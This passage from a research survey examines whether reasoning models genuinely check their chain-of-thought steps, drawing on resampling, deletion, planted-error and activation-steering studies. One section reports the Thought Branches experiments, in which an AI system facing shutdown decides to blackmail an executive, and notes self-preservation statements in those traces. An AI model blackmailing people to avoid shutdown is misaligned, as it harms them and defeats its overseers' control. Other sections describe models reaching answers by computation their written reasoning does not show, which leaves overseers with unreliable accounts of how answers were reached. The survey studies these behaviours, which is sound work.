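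The share of rollouts that reached the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13. Forced answering does not detect this rise, because at that point the model has not yet converted the number and the only answer in the text is 20. Over the next 20 sentences, the model works out that the number is 419,430 in decimal, which has 19 bits because it lies between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288). This conflicts with its earlier answer, and the model writes, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." It repeats the conversion, gets 419,430 again, and eventually suggests that leading zeros explain the difference.

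Bogdan and colleagues show five of the alternatives the model wrote in place of sentence 13. Three led to wrong answers, including one in which the model wrote the first digit as 0110, with the leading zero visible. The model's success on this problem therefore depended heavily on whether it tried another method.

This example also makes it harder to interpret the relatively low counterfactual importance of sentences labelled "self checking". Sentence 13 starts the check that corrected the answer, but it is labelled "plan generation", even though the purpose given in the next sentence is to "cross-verify". The label "self checking" first appears at sentence 46, where the model begins to confirm the answer by repeating arithmetic that was already right. If other traces follow the same pattern, the average for self-checking is low partly because checks that correct the answer are labelled as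 planning.

Bogdan and colleagues also left out sentences after the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer. Many routine checks come after that point and would have almost no importance by this measure.

### What a step changes in later steps

A step can also influence later text without changing the answer. To measure this, Bogdan and colleagues compare how often a similar later sentence appears when the model keeps an earlier sentence and when it replaces that sentence. One problem asks how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs for the page numbers of a 488-page book. In one trace, the model counts 48 fours in the units place when there are 49, so it gets a difference of 89 instead of 90.

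Keeping the sentence that states 89 raised the probability of the later remark "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" by 0.24. Keeping that remark raised the probability that the model would decide to go through each step again by 0.32. The remark was therefore partly a response to the result, and it helped cause more checking. But the trace still ended in a wrong answer. The right difference, 90, is even larger than 89, so the model could not work out which result was right by doubting the size of the difference.

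In another method, which acts on the network directly, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the model's token probabilities changed in later sentences. In the base-16 trace, blocking the sentence that first reaches 419,430 had a marked effect on the sentence "That seems correct", which follows the repeated conversion. This would happen if the model compared its new total with the old one, but also if it copied the old total. The sentence-to-sentence effects measured by attention blocking and by resampling agreed only loosely, with an average rank correlation of 0.20. One reason may be that blocking measures direct effects, while resampling includes effects that pass through the sentences in between.

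### Hand edits and ideas that come back

Editing and resampling can give different results. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared them in a fictional scenario where a company's AI system learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In some traces, the model decides to blackmail him. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or similar thoughts to see whether these would change the decision.

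Sentences written by hand, taken from another model, or taken from the same model in a different context had almost no effect. The effects were much larger when the researchers sampled sentences from the model at that point in the trace and kept those with the intended meaning. Some of these sentences eliminated blackmail entirely. A researcher who tried only handwritten sentences could have wrongly concluded that written doubts don't matter.

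The contrast is less clear in mathematics. In the blackmail traces, 24.5% of handwritten sentences and 11.4% of resampled ones had no visible effect on the text that followed. On MATH problems, the figures were 9.2% and 32.3% respectively, though the resampled sentences still had a slightly higher average effect (3.84 compared with 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 5). Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections may depend less on context than changes to a strategy do.

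Editing the numbers in a step can also make its True-Thinking Score too low. If a model detects that a number is wrong and ignores it, its confidence in the original answer stays the same, and the step gets the same low score as one the model never used. A model that is good at detecting errors could therefore appear to have more decorative steps than it does.

Models may also bring back an idea after a researcher removes it. For example, the answer may stay the same after someone deletes "let me verify this", but only because the model verifies the result three sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample until nothing similar appears in the rest of the trace, and the number of rounds this takes is the idea's resilience. They then measure the idea's effect using only the traces in which it never reappears.

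In the blackmail scenario, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds of removal, and removing them hardly changed the decision. Plans were harder to remove and had larger effects. Before the researchers accounted for ideas that came back after removal, all the categories seemed about equally important. A study of self-checking would need to account for repeated checks in a similar way, since models often check the same result several times.

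### Deleting one sentence at a time

Resampling needs hundreds of continuations for each sentence and a model that will continue a partly written trace. A method that needs less computation is to delete one sentence, show the model the rest and ask for an answer. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, used this on 16 models, including commercial ones whose weights are not public. They asked each model to reason step by step, then split its response into sentences. Necessity is the share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that lead the model to the same answer when each is shown alone with the question.

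The table gives some of their results, in percent, for GSM8K and for SST-2, a task in which the model decides whether a film review is positive or negative.

| Model | Necessity, GSM8K | Sufficiency, GSM8K | Necessity, SST-2 | Sufficiency, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8 | 80.3 | 0.1 | 98.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.8 | 88.7 | 14.8 | 91.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.6 | 93.4 | 10.8 | 96.7 |
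| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 | 16.5 | 79.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 91.3 | 5.7 | 39.8 | 44.3 |
| o4-mini | 87.5 | 1.7 | 88.3 | 1.6 |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most of the models write decorative reasoning and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models use their steps. But the figures for o4-mini, which has the highest combined scores, are hard to believe. In the sufficiency test on SST-2, the model is given the whole review and one sentence of reasoning. Guessing between the two options would match its earlier answer about half the time, but o4-mini matched it only 1.6% of the time. Just shuffling the sentences changed its answer in 91% of cases.

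The most likely explanation is that many of the model's responses contained no answer that the program could read. If the program counted these as changed answers, necessity would appear high even if the model had used none of its steps. The paper reports a similar mistake, which the researchers caught and corrected. On a task of sorting news by topic, the program had misread Claude's answers and given a necessity of 73%. The corrected figure was 3.5%.

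The test also covers only the reasoning a model writes in its response. OpenAI hides the raw trace of o4-mini, so the results can't show which steps in that trace affect the answer.

Basu and Chakraborty use the term "scaffolding" for cases in which reasoning greatly improves accuracy although few individual sentences are necessary. In their most striking example, Kimi-K2.5 scored 2% on GSM8K when it had to answer directly and 96% when it reasoned first, but deleting a sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time. The direct score may be misleading, because the same model scored 3% on SST-2 without reasoning, far below the 50% expected from guessing. In a further test, Basu and Chakraborty tried three forms of the direct prompt, got 0% with each and concluded that formatting was not the problem. But lack of ability cannot easily explain a score of 0% on a choice between two options.

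DeepSeek-V3.2 is a more convincing case, because reasoning raised its accuracy on GSM8K by 55 points, yet the measured necessity of its steps was about 4%. Necessity may be low because solutions repeat their intermediate results. If someone deletes "17 × 4 = 68" from a trace, the next line may still read "340 + 68 = 408". A model can also fill in a missing step, and it may not need the other steps if the sentence that states the answer is still there.

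*The Last Word Often Wins* measured how much the sentence stating the answer matters, using ready-made solutions to GSM8K problems. Putting errors into the last third of each solution lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model by 76 points, but similar errors lowered it by only 4 points when the answer sentence was removed. The paper also combined right and wrong reasoning with right and wrong answer sentences. The model was right 95% of the time when wrong reasoning ended in the right answer, but only 40% of the time when right reasoning ended in a wrong one.

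This effect was weaker in larger models. A 32-billion-parameter model followed the sentence giving the wrong answer only 1% of the time. The strongest models in the deletion study may therefore copy less, but they are also better at solving the problem again from the question. The paper recommends testing how well a model answers from the question alone before drawing conclusions from changes to the steps.

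### When several steps support the same answer

Basu and Chakraborty recognise that redundant reasoning could make genuine steps look decorative, but argue against this explanation. They reason that if a trace contains k independent routes to the answer, deleting one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so necessity should be at most 1/k. For GPT-5.4 on SST-2, a necessity of 0.1% would then require at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd.

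The argument uses an upper limit as if it were an estimate. Suppose a trace works out 17 × 24 as 340 + 68 and then again as 480 − 72. Each route alone gives 408, so deleting any one step leaves the other route complete and the answer unchanged. Necessity is therefore 0 even though there are only two routes. A necessity of 0.1% could come from two routes, a thousand routes, or a model that ignores its reasoning altogether.

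Experiments that delete several steps together report less redundancy than those that delete one at a time. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that, for four models on MATH-500, more than 90% of steps could each be deleted without changing the answer, at every level of difficulty. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) looked for the smallest set of steps that would still support the answer. Under an ordinary prompt, about 46% of steps were redundant, with 58% on easy problems and 34% on hard ones. The studies used different tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they are consistent with a model keeping its answer after losing almost any single step, but not after losing nearly all of them together.

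Even carefully chosen interventions may not reveal what a single step does. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) tried four kinds of change to individual steps, including deletion, to see whether different steps had different functions. The results showed no useful pattern. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since the model could recover the right answer from other steps even when an important one was changed.

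Influence can also be spread over many steps without any of them being redundant. Macar and colleagues took traces that a hint had biased towards a wrong answer and copied increasingly long portions into a prompt without the hint. The share of biased answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase. Scoring each sentence separately might make them all seem unimportant, even though together they changed the answer.

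Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, can account for steps that work together. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies them to failures of AI agents that occur only when two steps both go wrong. They also work when two steps each support a right answer. Suppose a derivation and a check are each enough for the model to answer 408, and with neither it always gets the problem wrong. Whichever step is added first raises the probability of 408 from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Averaging over both orders gives each step 0.5, whereas deleting one at a time would give each of them 0.

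This corrects the credit but doesn't show whether the check was genuine. A sentence that only repeats "so the answer is 408" could also be enough for the model to answer 408, and it would get the same 0.5.

The problem is especially serious for checks because most of them confirm a result that is already right. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples of decorative verification, a model solving a geometry problem about an octagon finds a side length of 4.14 inches. It then writes "Wait", calculates 10√2 − 10 to more decimal places and gets 4.14 again. Every sentence of this check has a score below 0.005. A careful recalculation and an empty one would both have almost no effect with the earlier steps intact, because the model already had good reason to answer 4.14.

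In the earlier invented set of 100 checks, the model kept its answer after 93 of them, and most or all of those 93 would score near zero for necessity. A study that measured only how each check affected the answer would label the great majority decorative, even though the checks' verdicts depended on whether the answer was right.

The sufficiency effect is meant to reveal support that the earlier steps would otherwise hide, and a low value suggests that the model isn't using the check's text. But the model wrote that text when the earlier numbers were right, and Zhao and colleagues leave it unchanged when they alter those numbers. If the earlier result had been 4.41 when the model began its check, a genuine check could have rejected it, and the model would then not have written the text they scored.

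## Planting errors to see whether the model catches them

A careful check and an empty one both lead to approval when a result is correct, so only an incorrect result can distinguish them. A model's own errors are hard to use for this test because someone has to find them first, and a model that got a problem wrong may lack the knowledge needed to recognize its mistake. Researchers therefore plant errors by altering a step in a solution the model got right, so they know where the error is and that the model can solve the problem.

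### How a model continues from a wrong step

In the experiment whose labels were discussed earlier, Jia and Mu alter a correct solution a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, cut it there and make the model continue. In one example, the original step is "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8." They change the 3 to 7 and the total to 12. If the model then writes that she has 8 apples, without comment, that is a silent bypass. If it writes that the number in the problem is 3, not 7, it has corrected itself. If it writes that she has 12 apples and gets the answer wrong, Jia and Mu call this error propagation.

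Self-correction counts as catching the error and error propagation as missing it, but silent bypass could be either. Jia and Mu make the model continue the same response because in a new turn it might solve the question again. This makes a fresh solution less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the model can still see the question.

The planted errors on GSM8K were changed numbers or swapped operations. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, they were false statements, such as a confident claim that a wrong option is right. The table shows how often each model followed the error, in percent, with its ordinary accuracy on the same questions in parentheses.

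| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9 (86.5) | 22.3 (74.8) | 40.9 (57.9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4 (55.3) | 62.8 (40.8) | 65.5 (40.1) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1 (38.5) | 2.7 (52.4) | 16.8 (20.2) |

Gemma and Llama are ordinary chat models, not reasoning models, and Jia and Mu edited short numbered solutions. Both models followed the planted errors more often on tasks they found harder. The same pattern appears within MMLU, where every question has four options. Gemma followed 7.5% of the errors in high-school psychology questions and 53.7% in global facts questions.

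The 40.9% figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high because of the misread answers mentioned earlier. In a small random sample, two people found error propagation in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard continuations, compared with 44% under the original labels. They found it in 15% of the MMLU continuations and none of the GSM8K ones, so the order of the three tasks stays the same.

### Separating difficulty from the type of error

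GSM8K was the easiest task for Gemma, but it was also the only one where the planted errors were altered numbers. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of error type, Jia and Mu added false statements to GSM8K solutions and altered numbers in some harder tasks. The clearest comparison uses multistep arithmetic, a BIG-Bench Hard task. These are Gemma's error propagation rates, in percent.

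| Planted error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Altered number or operation | 3.9 | 64.5 |
| False statement | 6.5 | 18.6 |

Gemma followed altered numbers about 16 times as often on the harder task. Jia and Mu also fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation, and the type of error for only 0.8%.

That summary leaves out a large effect in the table. On multistep arithmetic, the type of error made a difference of 46 percentage points, not far below the 61-point difference between the two tasks for altered numbers. This is probably because a wrong number goes straight into the next calculation, whereas the model can ignore a false remark about the answer. On object counting and logical expressions, altered numbers did slightly less harm than false statements. The harm therefore depends both on how hard the problem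 is for the model and on whether the next step uses the altered content.

The size of a numerical error made almost no difference to how often Gemma followed it. On multistep arithmetic, Gemma followed 68.1% of errors that raised a number by one and 66.4% of those that doubled it. If it had been checking whether its numbers were plausible, it should have caught the doubled ones more often. It wrote an explicit correction in less than 1% of these continuations, although it recovered without writing one in about a third.

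Some of the difficulty effect could also arise because any disturbance on a hard problem, even one that contains no error, might lead the model to a wrong answer. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) changed the units in partial solutions to GSM8K problems, for example from minutes to seconds, while keeping the mathematics valid. Even mid-sized models lost more than 5% of their accuracy. Experimenters therefore need to compare a planted error with an error-free edit at the same point.

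Jia and Mu provide some evidence that the models used the planted content. Continuations that went wrong repeated more of the words unique to the altered step than silent bypasses did. The difference is clear on GSM8K (38% vs. 27%) but tiny on BIG-Bench Hard (1.7% vs. 0.8%), where false statements contain few distinctive words.

### Errors in the traces of reasoning models

The distilled DeepSeek model followed far fewer planted errors than the two chat models on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu attribute this to reinforcement learning for reasoning, although the distilled models were trained on R1's traces rather than with reinforcement learning.

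A bigger problem is that Jia and Mu planted the errors in the numbered steps that the model writes after finishing its reasoning trace, so the experiment doesn't test the checks inside the trace. By the time the model writes those steps, the trace has usually reached an answer, which the model could copy if the trace was still in its context. The model's accuracy on GSM8K was also only 38.5%, far below its published score of about 85%. Jia and Mu attribute the gap to always choosing the most probable token.

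von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, did edit the traces themselves. They took correct traces from nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, using only problems that all the models had solved. They cut each trace at five points, changed or added a step there, and sampled eight continuations from the model that had written it. For most models and most kinds of edit, nearly every problem still had at least five right answers out of eight. Edits near the start did the most harm, and larger models recovered better.

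These recovery rates may overstate how well the models recover from errors, because another language model wrote the planted steps and not every one was wrong. In the paper's example, writing a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a new number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The step planted as an error correctly states that the new number is 500 plus the original and that this is 12 less than nine times the original.

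The harmless edits in this experiment are as informative as the errors because they show how a model reacts when nothing is wrong. In unedited traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. That share rose sharply after most edits, then returned to normal within about five sentences. It rose least after a correct step from another model. One model responded to such a step with "Wait, actually, that's correct", gave a reason and carried on. A model that was genuinely checking could behave this way, expressing doubt after both correct and incorrect steps but judging each by its content. However, doubt also rose after random characters and unrelated Wikipedia text, so some of the doubt may be a reaction to unfamiliar text.

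### Unhelpful thoughts and bad first steps

Two studies from 2025 found much weaker recovery. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) first asked distilled R1 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters to judge four kinds of text: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly changed question, and reasoning that reaches a wrong answer. The models were good at recognizing the first three kinds as unhelpful but poor at recognizing wrong solutions.

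When the researchers put the same texts at the start of the models' own reasoning, accuracy fell for every kind of text. Unrelated reasoning was among the most harmful, although the models had easily recognized it as irrelevant when asked. Larger models were more likely than smaller ones to continue a short piece of unrelated reasoning. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after wrong solutions helped considerably, but accuracy stayed well below what the models achieved when they reasoned from scratch.

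von Recum and colleagues object that this set-up uses none of the model's own reasoning and is closer to an attack on the prompt. The two results are compatible. A model that has already written part of a correct solution can return to it after an interruption, but a model whose trace begins with someone else's reasoning has nothing to return to except the question. The problems also differed, since von Recum and colleagues kept only those that every model could solve.

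*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines mistakes in the first step, defined as everything before the word "Alternatively". The researchers forced an answer right after that step. On problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, final accuracy was 40 points lower when this early answer was wrong than when it was right. This doesn't show that the first step caused the failure, because hard problems make both a bad start and a wrong final answer more likely. The gap was still 33 to 43 points when the problems were grouped by difficulty, but the groups were broad, so difficulty may still explain part of it.

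They then took the model's correct final explanation, removed the sentences that announced the answer, and used the rest as the first step of a new trace. To plant an error, they made a second version in which they changed the answer by 1 or 10 where it still appeared. They added "Alternatively" to both versions and let the model continue.

| Model | Final answer right after a correct first step (%) | Final answer right after an altered first step (%) |
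|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4 | 37.0 |

Liao and colleagues conclude that researchers have overestimated self-correction. But the correct version reveals the answer, so the difference between the columns reflects both the harm from a wrong answer and the help from a right one.

The table also gives a rough idea of whether the models could tell correct steps from altered ones. The distilled model recovered from 28.5% of altered steps and went wrong after 5.2% of correct ones. Qwen3-8B recovered more often, at 37.0%, but went wrong after 28.6% of correct steps. It also wrote about 8,000 further tokens after either kind of step, compared with about 1,000 for the distilled model. Qwen3-8B may have reworked the problem whatever the first step contained. If so, its extra recoveries would be weak evidence that it can detect errors.

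### The same error in the user's text and in the model's own

When a model misses a planted error, it might be unable to recognize the error or it might not be looking. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these possibilities by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message asks for 1 + 1 and adds "The answer is 3". In the other, the same sentence is the start of the model's response. The measure is

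blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text / accuracy with the error in the user's text).

A blind spot of 0 means a model recovers from errors in its own text as well as it does from the user's errors, and 1 means it recovers only from the user's. The average blind spot across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. These models could often fix an error but did not do so when it was in their own text. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average.

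Part of the difference may come from the conversation format. A model is expected to reply to a user's message, but it can stop after "The answer is 3" in its own response. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. The benchmark also contains only errors, so it doesn't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

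Most reasoning models had small or even negative blind spots, but there were exceptions. On GSM8K solutions containing errors, a distilled R1 model with 8 billion parameters reached the right answer 69.2% of the time when the error was the user's and 59.9% when it was the model's own. On trivial questions, which need the least reasoning, the figures were 90.6% and 46.2%, so the model was worse at correcting its own errors there than on GSM8K.

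A model can also notice an error and still fail to correct it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) attributes failed self-correction in four chat models mainly to the models not noticing errors as they write. But even when shown where the error was, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems, so noticing every error would still have left many problems unsolved.

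### What a silent bypass shows

In a silent bypass, the model reaches the right answer without using the corrupted result. If it writes that there are 8 apples straight after a step that gives 12, the 8 can't have come from that step, so some computation that the text doesn't report must have produced it. The written step was decorative in this sense, at least once it was wrong.

When a model silently bypasses an error, the text can't show whether it rejected the error or never used it, and only a rejection would be a check. Some silent bypasses don't need hidden computation, because the judge also used this label when the model wrote out a different route to the answer. The models may also sometimes have used correct values from steps before the error. That would fit the rise in silent bypasses from 37.2% for errors a quarter of the way through to 53.9% for errors three quarters of the way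 through.

Before this experiment, *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) had already distinguished open from silent recovery and reported evidence that different mechanisms produce them. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found silent recovery in reasoning models too. They had GPT-5 write reasoning with an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and placed that reasoning in the trace. In one case, the error leads to a conclusion of $20 in the trace, but the model then gives the correct answer, $18.

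On GSM8K, this happened in 55% to 78% of cases for three distilled R1 models, which corrected the error within the trace less than 6% of the time. Qwen3-4B recovered within the trace more often, in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH-500. Final answers alone would not show this difference.

Phan and colleagues interpret the silent recoveries as hidden error detection. They repeated the test on new problems to rule out memorized answers. They also hid the question before the model gave its final answer, to rule out that it was ignoring the trace and solving the question again. The recoveries persisted, but a trace normally repeats the numbers in the problem, so the model might have solved it again from those.

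Other evidence suggests that models can hold information about errors that their text doesn't express. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that distinguished right from wrong traces with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that saw only the text. The models stated nearly the same confidence in right traces (4.87 out of 5) as in wrong ones (4.55). This makes it plausible that models detect errors without mentioning them, but it doesn't show that detection caused the recoveries.

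### Tests on larger models

Jia and Mu tested no model with 70 billion parameters or more. Aravindan and Kejriwal tested 13 models, including much larger ones such as GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They gave each model the start of a ready-made GSM8K solution with a wrong calculation, such as 9 × 4 = 15. Small models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy, and the loss shrank greatly as model size increased.

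This agrees with the difficulty effect, since GSM8K is easy for the largest models, but it doesn't show whether they would follow errors on problems near the limit of their ability. The experiment also measured only final accuracy, so it can't show whether the models silently bypassed the errors or explicitly corrected them. The models were also continuing someone else's solution.

Liao and colleagues ran a small test on harder problems, using 53 competition questions, each with a wrong first step written by the distilled 7-billion-parameter model. Most of the eight reasoning models they tested scored 3.7 to 11.4 points lower than when they started from the question alone. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost nothing and solved 47.2%. The researchers had kept only first steps from which two smaller models failed to recover, so the test was hard for those models by design, but not necessarily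 for a larger one.

### Whether planted errors are too unlike the model's own

In all these experiments, a model may treat planted text differently from text it wrote itself. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text into models' responses that contradicted their usual preferences, such as a preference for one kind of video game over another. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognized that it hadn't written the text in 9% to 35% of cases. Models also often returned to their usual preference without mentioning the insertion, which would count as a silent bypass in a planted-error experiment.

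Models probably catch planted errors more often than their own, partly because the wording of a planted error is unfamiliar to them. Another reason is that whatever caused a model's own error may also affect its check, which isn't true of an error that a researcher adds to a correct solution.

The results on natural errors are consistent with this. When the distilled 8-billion-parameter R1 model reached a wrong conclusion in an unedited GSM8K trace, it rarely gave the right final answer. Phan and colleagues report that it did so on 1.9% of all problems, which works out to about 11% of the wrong traces. The other three models gave the right answer after 5% to 9% of their wrong traces. These rates are far below the recovery rates for planted errors, but the two sets of problems aren't equally hard. Natural errors occur mostly on problems the model can't solve, while the planted errors were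 spread over all the problems, most of which it could solve.

Jia and Mu reply that models increasingly receive wrong steps they did not write, from search results, software tools or other AI agents. That is a good reason to measure how models respond to such steps, but it doesn't show that they would respond the same way to their own mistakes. Tsui has a stronger defence. A model's failure to correct a natural error could always be due to a lack of knowledge, but if the model can fix a planted error in the user's text, that explanation is ruled out. Tsui accepts that the 64.5% doesn't estimate how often models miss their own errors. When Tsui showed models the errors they had made and left uncorrected, as if a user had made them, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. For the rest, the test doesn't show whether the models lacked the knowledge or failed to use it.

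Resampling could reduce both differences. A researcher could take a problem that the model usually solves, sample one step many times, as Macar and colleagues do, and keep the samples that contain a mistake. These errors would be in the model's own words, on a problem within its ability. The researcher could use the correct samples from the same point to measure how often the model rejects a correct step.

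## Using labels to find and steer checking behaviour inside the network

Planted errors show how often a model recovers, but not what the network does when that happens. To study that, researchers use labels to find patterns of activation that accompany checking or backtracking, then strengthen or weaken those patterns while the model writes. This can reliably change how many checks the model writes, but it is much harder to show that it changes whether the model actually compares anything.

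### From labels to a direction

The standard recipe is called the difference of means. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, applied it to three distilled R1 models with 1.5 billion, 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. The models wrote traces for 500 tasks in ten categories, and GPT-4o divided the traces into passages and gave each one of six labels. For each label and each layer, the researchers then calculated

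direction = mean activation at passages with the label − mean activation over all traces.

Suppose, to simplify, that a layer's activations at each token were only two numbers. If they average (3, 1) at backtracking passages and (1, 1) overall, the direction is the difference, (2, 0). As in the tool-call experiment by Esakkiraja and colleagues, while the model writes, the researchers then add the direction to the activations to encourage backtracking or subtract it to discourage it.

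Subtracting the overall mean activation from the mean for the labelled passages leaves their average difference from the rest of the text. For backtracking, that difference could reflect a signal that the current approach is failing, the word "wait", a late position in the trace or the presence of a candidate answer, and the subtraction can't separate these.

Venhoff and colleagues took some precautions against finding directions that represented only particular words rather than the behaviour. They included the token just before each labelled passage, where the model has not yet written the passage's first word. They also avoided early layers whose directions closely resembled the model's representations of particular tokens.

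On 50 new tasks, adding the directions for backtracking, uncertainty and example testing increased the share of text with those labels, and subtracting them reduced it. The experiment uses the labels both to define the directions and to measure whether steering worked, and Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes labelled passages wrongly. None of their six labels covers checking an earlier result, so the experiment tests behaviours related to checking but not checking itself.

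### A backtracking direction in a model that does not backtrack

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal that comes before backtracking. They ran DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter distilled R1 model and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same 300 traces and calculated a backtracking direction for each model. The most effective directions came from layer 10, 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the preceding sentence.

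The two models' directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Adding either direction made the reasoning model backtrack by about the same amount, but neither made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something that precedes backtracking, and that the reasoning model learned to respond to it from training on reasoning traces.

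They also tested whether the direction simply makes the word "wait" more likely. A model turns its last layer's activations into token probabilities by multiplying them by a large matrix. They multiplied the base model's layer-10 direction by that matrix, and the result did not favour "wait" or "but". Directions from later layers did favour these words but steered less effectively. Random noise and directions for other labels, such as deduction, had smaller effects, although noise also made "wait" noticeably more common.

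These controls show that the direction does more than make the model write a certain word. But the outcome was still measured as the share of words in the trace that were "wait" or "hmm". This could understate the base model's response, since a base model may rarely write "wait", as Kou and colleagues found for OLMo-3, and might express doubt in some other way.

The direction was also a poor detector of backtracking. It was active across much of the trace, including places where no backtracking followed, and it was sometimes inactive where the model backtracked. Ward and colleagues suggest that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking.

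### Making a model use a step it had ignored

Zhao and colleagues based their direction on the effect of steps rather than their wording. They subtracted the mean activation of steps with low True-Thinking Scores from that of steps with high scores, and called the result the TrueThinking direction. They then changed the activations only at the tokens of one step and tested the effect in two ways.

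The engagement test starts with cases where the model gives the right answer despite altered numbers in one step. The researchers add the direction at that step. If the answer becomes wrong, the model may have started to use the step. The disengagement test starts with cases where an altered step led the model to a wrong answer. The researchers subtract the direction to see whether the right answer returns. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed on MATH problems, with a random direction of the same size for comparison. Each figure comes from the layer where that direction worked best.

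| Model | Right to wrong, TrueThinking | Right to wrong, random | Wrong to right, TrueThinking | Wrong to right, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 49.8 | 2.0 | 69.2 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3.1 | 14.0 | 5.0 | 54.2 | 47.9 |
| Nemotron | 59.5 | 21.5 | 56.3 | 44.6 |

The effect on the Qwen model is large in both tests, and it carried over from the AMC problems that Zhao and colleagues used to calculate the direction. For the other two models, a random direction restored the right answer almost as often as the TrueThinking direction, so almost any disturbance of a misleading step may stop them from following it. The engagement test counts every wrong answer, not only the one that follows from the altered numbers, so in some cases the steering may have disrupted the calculation without making the model use the step.

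A third experiment is more convincing. Zhao and colleagues selected cases in which the trace contained altered numbers followed by a correct check, but the model still answered wrongly. Adding the direction at the check's tokens produced the right answer in up to about 51% of these cases, which random damage to a correct check is unlikely to do. Across their experiments, adding the direction increased attention to the steered tokens by 193% on average, and subtracting it reduced attention by 32.3%.

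This result is relevant to the second condition for genuine verification, that the verdict affects what the model does next. The correct check was already in the trace, and steering changed whether the model acted on it. But the model may not have compared the check's result with the earlier one, and could instead have taken its answer from whichever text it was now attending to most.

### Behaviour that probes can read but steering hardly changes

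Jia and Mu attempted the harder task of changing how a model responds to a planted error. They first trained probes on Gemma's activations around the altered step to predict whether the continuation would silently bypass the error, correct it or follow it. The best probe was right 75.3% of the time, compared with about 67% for always guessing the most common outcome.

An earlier version of the probe reached 99.9% accuracy with labels assigned by the keyword rule. When Jia and Mu replaced those labels with a judge's and kept the same activations, accuracy fell to 75.0%. The keyword labels had partly reflected which kind of error the researchers had planted, which the probe could easily detect. On 198 continuations labelled by a person, a probe for silent bypass was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 60.6% for always answering "bypass".

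Jia and Mu tried to steer the model by adding the direction that a probe used to recognise error-following, at various strengths, while the model wrote. This changed the model's behaviour no more than adding random directions did, over 11,556 generations. All 726 silent bypasses remained silent bypasses, and almost all the continuations that followed an error still followed it. There were too few self-corrections to draw a conclusion about them.

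They then tried combinations of up to eight directions. At best, 14 of 57 error-following continuations changed type (24.6%, confidence interval 15% to 37%). This was the highest rate among 66 combinations of directions and strengths, so chance may have inflated it somewhat. A continuation that stops following an error may also have bypassed the error without catching it.

Other attempts to act on error signals have had similar results. The probe from Yuan and colleagues separated right from wrong traces very well, but subtracting its direction raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points in two chat models. The strongest setting lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6 points. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes a probe that detects a corrupted earlier step. Replacing the corrupted value cut the probe's firing rate from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not rise proportionally.

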